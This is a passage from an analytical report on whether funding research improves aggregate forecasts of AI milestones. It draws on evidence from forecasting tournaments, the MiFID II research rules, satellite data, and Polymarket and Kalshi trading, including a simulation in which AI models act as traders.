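The experiment cannot show what the payments achieved because no comparable group worked without them. The crowdworkers differed from the main group in experience and effort as well as pay, and they did not know whose conclusions they were predicting. The organisers doubled the payments after seeing the results because the original scoring had been too harsh. Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and arguments before reaching her conclusions, so the forecasters may have influenced what they were trying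 to predict.

Rewards for beating other people can also distort forecasts. In the last ten days before some questions resolved, superforecasters' estimates of the chance of change were too low, and further off than those of ordinary teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were competing for first place. If a forecaster believes the chance is 5% but reports 0.5%, her Brier score improves slightly 95% of the time. It worsens enough the other 5% of the time to make her average score worse, but she may accept that risk for a chance to finish first.

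### Selecting forecasters or paying for research

A sponsor could also spend the money finding better forecasters. In the tournament's fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues compared small crowds of superforecasters with ordinary crowds about three times as large on the same 136 questions. The table shows the aggregates' Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

| System | Ordinary crowd | Superforecasters | Reduction |
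|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) | 20% |
| Team polls, weighted and extremized | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) | 23% |

Accuracy depended heavily on who was forecasting and did not differ significantly between markets and polls. A plain average of the superforecasters' answers scored 0.166, better than the most elaborate combination of the ordinary crowd's answers. When Atanasov and colleagues kept only two of the ten superforecaster teams, 24 to 28 people in total, the plain average still scored 0.176.

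The superforecasters' advantage remained after averaging, so it cannot have come only from having less independent noise. The two kinds of crowd were about equally well calibrated, but the superforecasters' aggregate had better discrimination, meaning it better separated events that happened from those that did not. We would expect this if superforecasters brought more information to the group, although less shared noise would have a similar effect.

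Finding superforecasters is expensive. Only the top 2% of forecasters qualified each season, so a sponsor has to follow about 50 people to find one. At $250 each, that is up to $12,500 in gift certificates per superforecaster, or about $300,000 for a group of 24, before staff and software. Over 136 questions, that is about $2,200 a question, slightly more than the cost of the week of research in the earlier examples. The sponsor also gets the ordinary crowd's forecasts, and the cost per question falls if the group stays together for several seasons, whereas research on one question usually helps only with that question.

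On this evidence, a sponsor with hundreds of questions is safer paying to select strong forecasters than paying for research, because selection has a measured effect on the aggregate and the tournament never measured what paid research would have added. But the superforecasters may have been better partly because they did more research. If so, the sponsor was still buying research, though it did not pay for each piece.

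Selecting the best forecasters is also less reliable when there are few questions. The correlation between ordinary forecasters' rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, even though each season had more than a hundred questions. A sponsor who picked the top 2% after a dozen AI questions would mostly pick people who had been lucky. The sponsor could recruit proven geopolitical forecasters instead, but that assumes their skill carries over to AI.

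### Forecasting separately, then sharing evidence

The Estimize result suggests that organisers should keep forecasters apart. Satopää and colleagues, however, advise organisers who plan to average forecasts to give everyone a common set of information first, since averaging reduces the influence of a fact that only one person knows. They cite an electronics company where a special team gathered information from finance, operations and marketing, and all the departments then based their sales forecasts on it.

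The two recommendations are easier to reconcile if we distinguish forecasts from the evidence behind them. Estimize showed users one another's forecasts, which give little indication of whether a forecaster knows something new or has copied someone else. The electronics company shared the underlying facts, which people can check and which can give many of them a good reason to change their forecasts.

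An organiser could therefore collect a private forecast from everyone, circulate the evidence, and then ask for a second forecast. The organisers of the experiment with Van Nostrand shared evidence in a similar way. Before she began her research, they gave her the forecasters' sources and arguments but removed their probabilities and overall opinions so that she would not anchor on them. For an AI benchmark, the organiser might circulate one forecaster's test results on a current model but not that forecaster's estimate of December's top score.

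An organiser who keeps both sets of forecasts can use the first average if the second round produces agreement without new evidence. The sponsor can also compare the two averages to see how much the shared research changed the aggregate.

There is less evidence for the full procedure than for its parts. In the Estimize pilot, disclosure after a blind forecast usually made the consensus worse. No experiment described here randomly varied whether people saw evidence without numbers. People who know that others will share their findings may do less research before the first round, as the students in Qiu and colleagues' experiment did. On a question that stays open for ten months, the first forecasts soon go out of date, so the organiser would have to repeat the procedure. By then, many forecasters would have seen the crowd's view elsewhere.

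Keeping forecasts independent also helps less when forecasters know little about the question. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes a long-running debate between researchers who fear herding and others who think that seeing other people's answers can ground wild guesses. A forecaster who doesn't know how fast benchmark scores usually rise might improve the average by moving towards the crowd. The organiser could instead give her past scores, which would correct her guess without showing her the other forecasts.

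Highly skilled forecasters may gain little from further disclosure. A plain average of superforecasters' answers did about as well as methods designed to extract dispersed information, except shortly before questions resolved. Satopää and colleagues infer that these forecasters, who could already talk to their teammates, had very little unshared information. More discussion would not have helped such a group much, but a new finding from outside it still could.

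## Evidence from paid research on company earnings

Company earnings are the best place to study paid research outside the laboratory. Investment firms buy a lot of research, and companies report results every quarter, so thousands of forecasts resolve each year. Commercial databases record each analyst's forecast and the consensus, and the share price provides a second aggregate to compare with the consensus.

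Most of the recorded forecasts come from sell-side analysts, who work for brokers and send their research to the brokers' clients. Buy-side analysts work for a single investment firm, which keeps their findings to itself. Research becomes more private when money moves from the sell side to the buy side, and a 2018 change in European law moved some money that way.

### A rule that cut research budgets

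European brokers used to charge investment firms for research through trading commissions. MiFID II, a European Union law on financial markets, ended this on 3 January 2018 by requiring the firms to pay for research separately, either out of their own profits or by charging their clients openly. *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* (Fang, Hope and colleagues, 2020) reports that most firms chose to bear the cost themselves. Firms also had to show that the research they bought improved their investment decisions, a test that did not apply to research by their own staff.

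An earlier draft with the same title, by Fang, Hope and colleagues (2019), cites a survey in which European fund managers cut their 2018 budgets for research on shares by 20%, or $300 million. This implies they had been spending about $1.5 billion a year.

Researchers could compare European companies with North American ones, which the rule did not cover directly. If forecast errors fell by 10% in Europe and by 4% in North America, the estimated effect of the rule would be the difference, 6 percentage points. The estimate is sound only if errors would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without the rule.

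In *Should information be sold separately?*, Guo and Mota (2021) made this comparison and found that fewer analysts covered each European company. The figures in the table come from their summary of the working paper, *How Mifid II has increased competition and improved research quality*, published by IR Impact. Fang and colleagues used about 11,000 yearly observations of European companies and 14,000 of North American ones. In *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research*, Lang, Pinto and Sul (2019) used quarterly forecasts.

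| Study | Control group and period | Fall in analysts per company | Companies that lost most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Mota | US, 2014 to 2018 | 7.67% | Large (10.74%) |
| Fang and colleagues | US and Canada, 2015 to early 2019 | 6.12% | Small, or with few institutional owners |
| Lang and colleagues | US, 2015 to 2018 | About 10% | Medium-sized (25%) and large (13%) |

The disagreement about company size matters for the aggregate because a company's consensus barely changes if it goes from twenty analysts to eighteen, but disappears if it loses its only analyst. Fang and colleagues count 238 European companies that lost all their analysts in 2018 and 2,904 that kept at least one. The earlier draft counted 334 companies that had lost all their analysts, 305 of which had only one the year before.

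### Better analysts, much the same consensus

Forecasts became more accurate as the number of analysts fell. According to IR Impact, forecast errors for the affected companies were 18.02% lower than before the rule. Guo and Mota say this happened because inaccurate analysts dropped out and those who stayed improved. They attribute both changes to competition, since analysts who charge for their research have to persuade clients to buy it.

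Fang and colleagues separated the two reasons by comparing the same analysts' forecasts for the same companies before and after the rule. Across these 156,448 forecasts, errors on European companies still fell relative to errors on North American companies, so the departure of weak analysts cannot explain the whole improvement. Lang and colleagues also found that the remaining analysts covered fewer companies, spent longer on each forecast and predicted about 12% more items besides earnings.

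Paid research did not clearly improve the consensus earnings forecast. In a 2019 draft, Fang and colleagues found that paid research had little effect on the error of the consensus or the spread of forecasts around the consensus. In the 2020 version, they test individual forecasts instead.

Both results could be true if analysts mainly corrected errors that averaging would have removed anyway. Suppose seven analysts forecast a company's earnings, and each forecast's error combines a shared part with a variance of 15 and an individual part with a variance of 5. Each analyst's mean squared error is 20, and the consensus's is 15 + 5/7, or about 15.7. One analyst then leaves, and the other six reduce their individual variance to 3. Each remaining analyst's error falls by 10%, to 18, but the consensus error falls by only about 1%, to 15.5. A change that small would be very hard to detect with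 a single year of data after the rule.

The analysts may also have had more help from the companies. *The Effects of MiFID II on Voluntary Disclosure* reports that European companies issued more earnings guidance after the rule and made it more thorough, especially where analysts' research had declined. An analyst who copies better guidance becomes more accurate without doing better research. Lang and colleagues found signs that analysts also tried to please managers. The analysts issued more "buy" recommendations while lowering their earnings forecasts, which made the forecasts easier for companies to beat.

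Later work disputes the claim that the weakest analysts left. Guo and Mota found that inaccurate analysts were more likely to drop out, and Fang and colleagues reported the same in their 2019 draft. But in a 2023 version of their paper, Lang and colleagues report that more accurate, experienced and senior analysts were more likely to leave for the buy side. The difference matters because the public consensus loses a good analyst's forecast when she moves to the buy side, although her new employer's trades may still bring her findings into the share price.

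Some research did move in this way. Fang and colleagues compared investment firms' staff lists from June 2017 and April 2019 and found that European firms had added buy-side analysts relative to North American ones. Buy-side analysts also attended more of European companies' earnings calls, and those who attended each asked roughly one more question. These findings measure the analysts' effort, but outsiders can't measure their accuracy because their forecasts are private.

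### How much news reached prices early

If private research makes a share price more accurate, the price should reflect more of a company's results before the company announces them. Lang and colleagues therefore measured how much prices moved on the day of the announcement. European prices moved more than before, relative to American ones, which suggests that investors had learned less in advance.

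They also measured the share of each quarter's total price movement that occurred on days when analysts revised their forecasts. After the rule, this share fell because there were fewer forecasts, even though individual forecasts moved prices more. The rule had made the average forecast more informative but reduced the information from analysts' forecasts as a whole.

Prices could move more on announcement day even if they had not become worse forecasts, because companies often publish guidance with their results and that guidance may have become more thorough. The abstract of the 2023 version no longer mentions an overall deterioration and reports that companies responded with more informative events for investors.

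Pursiainen, Li and Liu (2020), in *Analyst Incentives, Stock Price Informativeness, and Market Fragility*, conclude that European share prices became more informative after the rule, based on the finding that companies' share prices followed the market as a whole less closely. A price that contains more facts about one company should follow the market less closely, but random trading in the company's shares would also weaken the link. This measure is therefore weaker evidence about forecasting than a direct comparison of prices with later earnings would be.

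Trading also became more expensive. Fang and colleagues found a wider gap between the buying and selling prices of European shares, as did Lang and colleagues. Markets Media's *MiFID II unbundling damaged research and liquidity in London's main market* reports a similar finding by researchers at the University of Bath. Fang and colleagues caution that other parts of MiFID II changed how shares trade, so the research rule may not be the cause. If the rule did widen the gap, it would have given traders less reason to act on small discoveries, because a wider gap takes more of the profit.

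Together, these studies give good evidence that the surviving analysts improved, but not that either aggregate did. They also test only a cut in research budgets combined with a new way of paying. A sponsor of research on AI benchmarks would instead be adding money to a field with far fewer professional forecasters.

### Counting cars from space

Satellite images provide a more direct test of private data. Companies such as RS Metrics and Orbital Insight use them to count cars in retailers' car parks, and sell the counts to professional investors, including hedge funds. A fuller car park usually means higher sales, so a buyer can estimate a retailer's results weeks before the retailer publishes them.

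Katona, Painter and colleagues studied this trade in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, published in 2025. Their data covered about 67,000 stores of 44 large US retailers from 2011 to 2017. Counts of parked cars predicted the retailers' results. An investor who bought shares in retailers with unusually strong growth in parked cars and bet against those with unusually weak growth would have earned 4% to 5% more than a benchmark over the three days around the earnings announcement.

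This return is for a hypothetical strategy, before subtracting the price of the data, so it doesn't show what any customer earned. The evidence that customers used the data comes from trading patterns. After satellite coverage of a retailer began, short sellers, who profit when a price falls, became better at anticipating bad results. Individual investors tended to be on the other side of these trades.

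Prices did not incorporate the car counts before the announcements. If they had, investors could not have earned 4% from the announcements. Investors with the data gained largely from people without it, and the price did not clearly improve as a forecast. In laboratory markets, traders also profited from their signals while prices stayed almost flat.

Other evidence is more favourable. In *Big Data as a Governance Mechanism* (2019), Christina Zhu found that the arrival of satellite images and data on consumers' purchases made stock prices more informative, especially where professional investors had more to gain from research. The two studies cover different data and companies, and the effect on prices may also take time to appear as more investors buy a new product. A satellite count can remain profitable for years if only three funds have it, but fifty funds will compete to trade on it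 first.

A forecaster who privately runs a benchmark on a new AI model is in a similar position to an early buyer of car counts. But retailers' shares are much easier to trade in large amounts than most contracts on AI milestones, so even Zhu's more favourable result may not apply to those contracts.

### How much a share price contains

Over longer periods, more data has made some share prices better forecasts of companies' later earnings. *Where Has All the Data Gone?* (Farboodi, Matray and colleagues, 2022) found that the prices of large, fast-growing companies became more informative, but those of other companies did not. The paper explains the difference with a model in which investors process data about the companies where it is most valuable, and information about large growth companies becomes more valuable as they get larger.

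This evidence links data to better prices only where investors choose to use the data. A prediction market on a leading AI developer's next model might attract far more research than one on an obscure safety benchmark, even if both matter equally to a planner.

Bond (2025), in *How well do financial prices aggregate dispersed information?*, estimates how many typical investors' private information would be as useful as the price alone. For the US stock market as a whole, his estimate is about 0.06 investors, so learning what one typical investor knows would be much more informative than seeing the price.

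Nobody can observe investors' private information directly, so Bond infers it from the fact that someone has to own every share. Suppose investors privately learn good news about future dividends. They cannot all increase their holdings, because the number of shares is fixed, so the price rises until the average investor expects the same return as before. An outsider who sees only past dividends and prices does not know why the price rose, and he lowers his forecast of the return because high prices have tended to precede low returns. The gap between his forecast and the average investor's indicates how much more the investor knows.

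For example, suppose the good news raises the price by 0.5 and eventually adds 0.5 to investors' return, and the outsider lowers his forecast return by 0.2 for each unit the price rises. In Bond's formula, the investor's precision (one divided by the variance of her error) is 1 + (0.2 × 0.5)/0.5 = 1.2 times the outsider's. Bond then tries to remove the part of this advantage that comes from knowing what reasons, other than news, investors might have to trade. This part cannot be separated exactly, so Bond sets a limit on its size by assuming that investors buy less when the price rises.

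He estimates that a typical investor's information reduces the variance of future dividends by about 20%. At a ratio of 0.06, the price alone would reduce it by only about 1.5%. But the investor's information adds just 0.03 to 0.04 percentage points to her expected return, or $300 to $400 on a $1 million investment. Most stock market movements come from changes in the return investors demand, which knowledge of dividends does not help predict.

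Farboodi and colleagues and Bond measure different things, so their findings are compatible. If new data doubled both the information in the price and the information a typical investor has, the price would become a better forecast, but Bond's ratio would stay at 0.06. The low ratio suggests that a market can leave a great deal of research unused, as Page and Siemroth also found in laboratory markets.

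Bond's number describes one very large market and should not be applied to a contract on an AI benchmark. It also depends on assumptions, including that news is normally distributed and that news about dividends is uncorrelated with changes in the return investors demand. A contract that pays $1 if a model reaches a score by December has no long stream of dividends, so changes in required returns should affect its price much less. Its price has other sources of noise, such as small budgets and enthusiastic fans.

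### Cheap data and distant forecasts

Much alternative data, including car counts, card payments, web traffic and social-media posts, describes a company's current quarter and reveals little about how it will be doing in five years. In *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (2024), Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard found that such data can improve analysts' short-term forecasts while making their long-term ones worse.

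Their explanation is that analysts move their effort to the horizon where information has become easier to get. Suppose an analyst divides 40 hours between forecasting next quarter's earnings and earnings in four years, and the value of her work on each is proportional to the square root of the hours she spends. She does best by spending 20 hours on each. If a new data feed then doubles the value of any given amount of short-term work, she does best by spending 32 hours on next quarter and 8 on the distant forecast. The value of her short-term work rises to about two and a half times its old level, and the value of her long-term work falls by 37%.

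The total value of her work has risen, so she has not made a mistake. Some of what she learns about next quarter may also help her forecast later years. Her forecasts for those years get worse only if this help doesn't make up for the hours she no longer spends on them.

Dessaint and colleagues tested the idea on analysts' earnings forecasts from 1983 to 2017, at horizons of up to five years. They measured how much of the variation in actual earnings across companies the forecasts explained. Short-term forecasts became more informative over the period, while long-term forecasts became less so. Because many other things changed during those years, they also compared analysts by how much data was available about the companies they covered on StockTwits, a social network where investors discuss shares. Greater exposure to this data was associated with better short-term forecasts and worse long-term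 ones.

The comparison makes the explanation more convincing, but StockTwits users choose which companies to discuss, and those companies may differ in other ways. The comparison also concerns individual analysts' forecasts rather than their average. Averaging could remove some of the extra errors, but it can't supply information about the distant future if all the analysts stop studying it.

AI forecasters have a similar choice. Leaderboards, release announcements and test results on current models are easy to find and are most useful for predicting the next few months. Evidence about whether progress will continue for another decade is harder to find. A prize for accuracy adds to the imbalance, because forecasters can win it for predicting December's benchmark score long before anyone can score a forecast of general AI. LEAP's plan to use accuracy on short-term questions as a guide to long-term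 forecasts could have the same effect if forecasters focus on the questions that will establish their reputation.

The earnings evidence supports this concern for AI questions that will resolve in a few years, but it is much weaker for those that may take decades. An earnings forecast four years ahead concerns the same quantity as one for next quarter, and analysts can learn from many companies' past results. Forecasters of general AI have no earlier instances to learn from. They might neglect questions about it even if short-term data were expensive, because they do not know what research would help.

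A sponsor who wants better long-range forecasts could pay for long-range research separately, so that forecasters would not have to choose between it and improving next month's scores. The sponsor would have to judge the research by its evidence and reasoning, since the outcome would come too late to determine the payment. Publishing the research would also let other forecasters look for mistakes, which matters more when no early result is likely to expose those mistakes.

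## Evidence from real-money prediction markets

Researchers can compare the price of a prediction-market contract directly with the outcome because the contract depends on the answer to one question, whereas a share price depends on many years of future profits. On Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, they can also follow each account's trades because the site settles them on a public blockchain.

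### A skilled minority

Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2026) used Polymarket trading records in *Prediction Market Accuracy* to find out whether the platform's accuracy comes from the whole crowd or a small part of it. Their data cover $13.76 billion of trading by 1.72 million accounts in 210,322 markets from 2023 to 2025. Nechepurenko (2026) describes their method in detail in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*.

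Because some traders get rich by luck, the study tests whether each account picked the right side more often than chance would explain. It simulates 10,000 alternative histories for each account, keeping the events, prices, amounts and trading times but choosing at random for each event whether the trader was buying or selling. The study calls a trader skilled if fewer than 5% of these histories do as well as the real one.

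Suppose a trader makes ten $10 bets at even odds, each on a different event. If she picked sides by tossing a coin, she would win at least nine of them about 1.1% of the time and at least eight about 5.5% of the time, so she would need at least nine wins to count as skilled. A trader who makes only one bet can never pass, however much she wins, because a coin toss would pick the winning side half the time.

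The study classed 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, as skilled winners. Another 29%, the lucky winners, made money without passing the test for skill, and about two-thirds lost money. The skilled accounts and a few market makers (traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell) took just over 30% of all the gains, and the lucky winners took the rest.

Up to one unskilled trader in twenty would pass this test by chance, so the label is weak evidence that any one account is skilled. The researchers therefore randomly divided the events into two sets and tested the accounts on each. Of the accounts that passed on the first set, 44% also passed on the second, compared with about 5% expected from luck alone. The equivalent figure in published studies of mutual-fund managers is about 10%. This result shows that traders' skill carried over to other questions, but it does not show that the skill lasted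 from one year to the next, because both sets mixed earlier and later events.

The skilled accounts' trades predicted both the next change in price and the final outcome. Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* attributes most price discovery to these accounts and states that the majority's trades do not improve accuracy. However, predicting the next price change is limited evidence that a trader improves accuracy. If a trader reacts to an announcement ten seconds before everyone else, her trade predicts the price change that follows, but the price would have reached the same level without her.

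### Where the skill comes from

Three per cent of Polymarket's traders is still more than a hundred times the size of the tournament crowds that Atanasov and colleagues studied. These traders are spread over many questions (98,906 events, according to The Jerusalem Post), but the result does not show that a handful of experts could replace the market.

The other traders also matter, because their losses fund the skilled traders' profits, just as noise traders' losses pay for research in theory.

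The study does not show that skilled traders pay for research. The IAQF, a quantitative-finance association, published a summary of it for a seminar by the study's co-author Theis Ingerslev Jensen (IAQF, 2026). According to the summary, skilled traders react to public news when it arrives, remove inconsistencies between prices and exploit the crowd's mistakes. This takes effort, but a trader can do it without private information about the event.

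For example, suppose a contract on a model's release by June costs 40 cents and one on its release by December costs 35 cents. The prices are inconsistent, because a model released by June has also been released by December. A trader can buy "no" on June for 60 cents and "yes" on December for 35 cents, paying 95 cents for a guaranteed return of at least $1. Her trades make the two prices consistent and therefore more accurate, although she knows nothing about the model.

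The skilled group also includes people with very different kinds of knowledge. Nechepurenko notes that a basketball bettor who reads injury reports quickly and an official with access to state secrets could both pass the test. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency make up about 90% of the trading in the study, and he argues that researchers need separate results for each category.

AI contracts are a very small part of this evidence. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, count 3,969 science and technology markets among about a million standard yes-or-no markets, compared with 483,663 in sports. A platform-wide result could therefore hold even if nobody did useful research on AI.

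Qin and Yang also found larger forecast errors in markets with more one-sided trading, which researchers often treat as a sign of informed traders. This is only a correlation, and difficult questions or popular causes may attract one-sided trading. Still, it shows that trading that looks informed is not enough to establish that a price is accurate. Qin and Yang had too little data to measure one-sidedness in science and technology markets.

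### A comparison with earnings analysts

In September 2025, Polymarket introduced contracts on whether companies' quarterly earnings would beat the analysts' consensus. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, compared the first 299 of these contracts with the analysts' later forecasts. One day before the announcements, the market favoured the correct outcome 77% of the time, against 62% for the analysts. Gómez-Cram's article gives the market's figure as 78%.

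The market's advantage looks smaller when compared with always predicting that a company will beat the consensus, which would have been right for 74% of the companies in this sample. The market did better than this rule on only about nine contracts. Seven days before the announcements, it did worse than the rule, with 68% of its predictions correct.

The analysts scored low partly because they tend to lower their forecasts to please companies' managers. The market's traders seem to have allowed for this, since they expected a beat in 81% of cases, while the analysts' revised forecasts implied one in only 56%. Anyone could have learned about this tendency from past results without buying research.

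Share-price reactions to the results are better evidence that the market contained additional information. The gap between a company's earnings and the analysts' forecast explained 3.6% of the variation in these reactions, and the gap between earnings and the market's forecast explained 4.0%. Together the two gaps explained 5.8%, so each forecast contained information that the other lacked.

Probably little of this information came from research that traders bought specifically for these contracts. The average contract attracted only about $23,000 of trading, which leaves little profit to pay for expensive research. Some traders may have reused research they had done to trade the companies' shares.

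### The private polls of 2024

The best-known case of commissioned research comes from the 2024 US presidential election, when a trader who bet on Donald Trump paid for private polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. This question can help if some of a candidate's supporters hide their own preference from pollsters but will talk about other people's. It can also mislead, since people may be wrong about their neighbours.

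In the autumn of 2024, prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading poll-based models did. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) recounts critics' explanations for the gap. Rajiv Sethi, an economist who studies these markets, suggested that a trader was manipulating the price. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Until then, people who saw the price could not tell whether the trader had good evidence, bad evidence or a political aim.

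Election markets can be large enough for a trader to recover the cost of this kind of research. Suppose a trader pays $100,000 for a set of polls and concludes from them that a 55-cent contract is worth 65 cents. He expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so he would need to buy a million contracts, for $550,000, to expect to recover the cost of the polls. Polymarket's contracts on the winner of the presidential election attracted about $3.6 billion of trading. PredictIt, a smaller site, limits each trader to $850 in any one type of contract, so the same trader could expect to make only about $155 there.

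Trump won, so the man who bought the polls was right, but this does not establish that his research made the price more accurate. Crane and Strumpf calculated average daily Brier scores for the national race, where lower scores are better. The four markets without a low limit on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and the three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. These scores cover many days, but they all depend on the same election result.

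A forecaster who held steady at a 58% chance of a Trump win earned a Brier score of 0.176, and would have scored 0.336 if he had lost. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 either way. If the true chance was 50%, the 58% forecast scored better by luck and was slightly worse on average. For someone who initially thought the true chance was equally likely to be 50% or 58%, Trump's win should raise the probability that it was 58% from 50% to only 54%.

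Kalshi, one of the two largest prediction markets, scored better than the models in all seven battleground states, but these results add little evidence because polling errors tend to affect many states at once. The effect of the private polls is also hard to separate from other traders' opinions. Of the money that people with more than 5,000 trades placed in Kalshi's main contract, 64% was on Trump. Measuring what the polls added would require knowing what the price would have been if their buyer had not traded.

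The same election shows that a small market can be less accurate than free public research. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 contests for the House of Representatives six days before the vote. Together they attracted less than $250,000, and few people had much to gain from doing their own research. Kalshi's prices scored 0.241 on these contests, while the model published by the website FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 (lower is better).

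### Trading on OpenAI's launches

On many AI milestones, the best-informed people work for the developers. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) lists several OpenAI product launches among events that may have attracted trading on confidential information. Analysts flagged 77 suspicious positions across 60 wallets (trading accounts) in OpenAI-related contracts, and in February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee over trading on prediction markets.

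A suspicious position does not prove a leak. *Prediction Market Accuracy* has its own screen for possible insiders, which flags an account if it opened within seven days before an event, traded only on that event and stopped when the event was settled. The account must also have traded at least $1,000 and made at least $1,000 in profit. The screen flagged 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758. Nechepurenko points out that it could also catch a newcomer who placed one lucky bet on a famous event, or a trader who opens a new account for each event for privacy.

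The flagged accounts' trades predicted the final outcomes, but the screen partly guarantees this result because it excludes accounts that lost money. Their trading did not significantly reduce the error in prices. The study's skill test cannot identify such traders either, because it needs many bets. It classed three accounts that had bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as lucky. US prosecutors later charged a soldier, who had helped plan that operation, with using classified information to make about $410,000 on Polymarket.

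Both research and trading on leaks can make a market price more accurate. A forecaster who tests current models or studies the supply of computer chips may discover something that nobody knew, while an employee who bets on a launch date reveals something that her company already knows and will soon announce. A sponsor who offers traders more money will attract more leaks as well as more research.

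Leaks can also make research less profitable for outsiders. Suppose an outsider estimates from her research that a launch by Friday has a 60% chance, and the contract costs 50 cents. She expects to make 10 cents on each contract. Now suppose one in five possible sellers is an employee who will sell only if there will be no launch, and the others will sell either way. Finding a willing seller then lowers the chance of a launch to about 55% and her expected profit to about 4.5 cents per contract.

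### Whether the price moved early enough

A planner benefits from a leak only if the price moves while she still has time to act. Nechepurenko's *ForesightFlow* proposes measuring what share of a price's total movement came before the public news. If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 65 cents just before the announcement and then pays $1, it scores 56%, because 45 of the 80 cents of movement came before the news.

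This score measures how far the price moved but not how early. Suppose the contract was open for 60 days. If the price stayed at 20 cents until two days before the announcement and then jumped to 65 cents, the average Brier score would be 0.62, compared with 0.64 if there had been no leak. If it had jumped after 30 days, the average would be 0.38. The trader could make the same profit in both cases, but only the earlier jump would help a company much in planning its next quarter.

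The available data cannot show how often prices move early. In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) tried to apply a version of the measure to 12,708 Polymarket markets on military events, regulation and company announcements. He could calculate it for only 88, often because the question was ambiguous or the time of the first public news was unclear. The score stayed about the same in only 12 of these when he slightly changed the assumed time of the news.

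He divided the 88 markets into six groups, and in each group the median price had moved away from the eventual outcome before the news arrived. This could happen even if traders were well informed, because a contract on a launch by 30 June should lose value each week that passes without a launch, even if the launch finally comes on 29 June. Correcting for this effect brought one group's score close to zero but left another's clearly negative. The results show no general tendency for prices to anticipate the news, but the sample is too small to rule out useful early movements in some markets.

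Testing whether suspicious trading made prices on OpenAI's launches more accurate would require the price history of each contract, including those on which nobody made a suspicious profit, and a reliable time for the first public report. The number of suspicious wallets is not enough, because a few large wins just before an announcement could leave the price no more accurate for most of the contract's life.

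### Why distant dates attract little research

Contracts on general AI and other distant milestones have few insiders, so their prices depend more on research. But traders have to put up their money at once and may wait years to be paid. This reduces trading and makes prices less accurate, which Maresca (2026) calls the long-horizon problem in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*

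Suppose a trader's research convinces her that a 50-cent contract has a 60% chance of paying $1. She expects to make 10 cents, or 20%. That is an excellent return if the contract settles next week. If it settles in five years, a bond paying 4% a year would earn slightly more, almost 22%, with much less risk. Buying more contracts would not help, because each one has a lower expected return than the bond. She could sell early at 60 cents, but only if other traders came to agree with her.

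Contracts on unlikely events are especially prone to mispricing when traders must tie up their money for years. Suppose a contract on general AI within two years trades at 5 cents, and a trader is certain that it will not happen. She can buy "no" for 95 cents and make 5 cents, a return of 5.3%. A bond paying 4% a year would earn 8.2% over the same period. She therefore has no financial reason to trade, and the price can stay at 5 cents even if well-informed traders think the chance is below 5%. For the same reason, prices for almost certain events can stay too low.

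Maresca cites a 2013 study by Page and Clemen of more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former prediction market. Prices were fairly accurate when a contract was close to settling. With more than 100 days to go, prices of 20 and 80 cents were 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points too close to 50%. Traders usually have less information about events that are further away, which could also explain part of the gap.

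Low trading volume also makes it harder to recover the cost of research. If a trader spends $2,000 on a week of research and finds a gap of 10 cents between the market price and her estimate, she has to buy 20,000 contracts to break even, even if she does not have to wait for her money. At 50 cents each, those contracts cost $10,000. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 markets on risks such as wars and bank failures, and finds that the median one has had $82,000 of trading over its lifetime. A $10,000 order in such a market could push the price most of the way to her estimate before she had bought enough contracts.

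### Paying interest on positions

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025, at rates Maresca gives as 3.25% and 4% respectively. Few long-term contracts have both opened and settled since then, so he tested interest payments in a simulation with AI models as traders.

Each session had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with $10,000 each. They traded a contract on an event whose true probability was either 5% or 95%. None knew the probability, but each was privately told how many times the event had happened in 200 random trials. After ten rounds of trading, they could invest their remaining cash safely at 4% a year or in a riskier asset with an average return of 10%.

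Maresca varied whether the event was settled after four days or two years and whether the market paid interest on positions. He ran 100 sessions of each of the four combinations. The traders' clues were equally good in all of them, so a lack of information could not explain any effect of the longer wait.

| Time to settlement | Interest on positions | Share of traders' wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|
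| Four days | No | 74.9% |
| Two years | No | 16.9% |
| Two years | Yes | 61.6% |

Without interest, the longer wait increased the error in prices by only 0.72 percentage points. An economic model that Maresca adapted to the experiment had predicted an increase of about 6 points. Paying interest removed about 83% of the actual increase. Interest had a large effect on how much the traders invested but a small effect on accuracy, because the price had not been far wrong without it.

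The simulation probably understates the problem for real AI questions. Maresca left out cautious traders after early trials in which they mostly avoided the market. The remaining traders all had good information about the event, unlike forecasters of general AI. Two years is also short compared with the time many forecasts of general AI take to resolve.

More importantly, the traders received their information free, so the simulation cannot show whether interest would lead anyone to do more research. Interest at the market rate would compensate the trader in the earlier example for waiting five years, but to recover the $2,000 she had spent, she would still have to find people willing to sell her 20,000 contracts at about 50 cents. The interest would also be uncertain, because the sites calculate it on a position's current value. If the price fell from 50 to 25 cents, she would earn interest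 on only half of what she had paid for the contracts, even if her research eventually proved right.

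## Forecasts of AI milestones by panels and surveys

No published experiment appears to have paid a random selection of forecasters to research AI questions and then scored the aggregate. Such an experiment would need two groups answering the same questions at the same time, with only one group paid to do research.

Existing panels and surveys have no such comparison group, so they cannot show how accurate the aggregate would have been without the research. They do show how far off the aggregates were, whether forecasters erred in the same direction and, in a few cases, how much forecasters changed their forecasts after weeks of reading and discussion.

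### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

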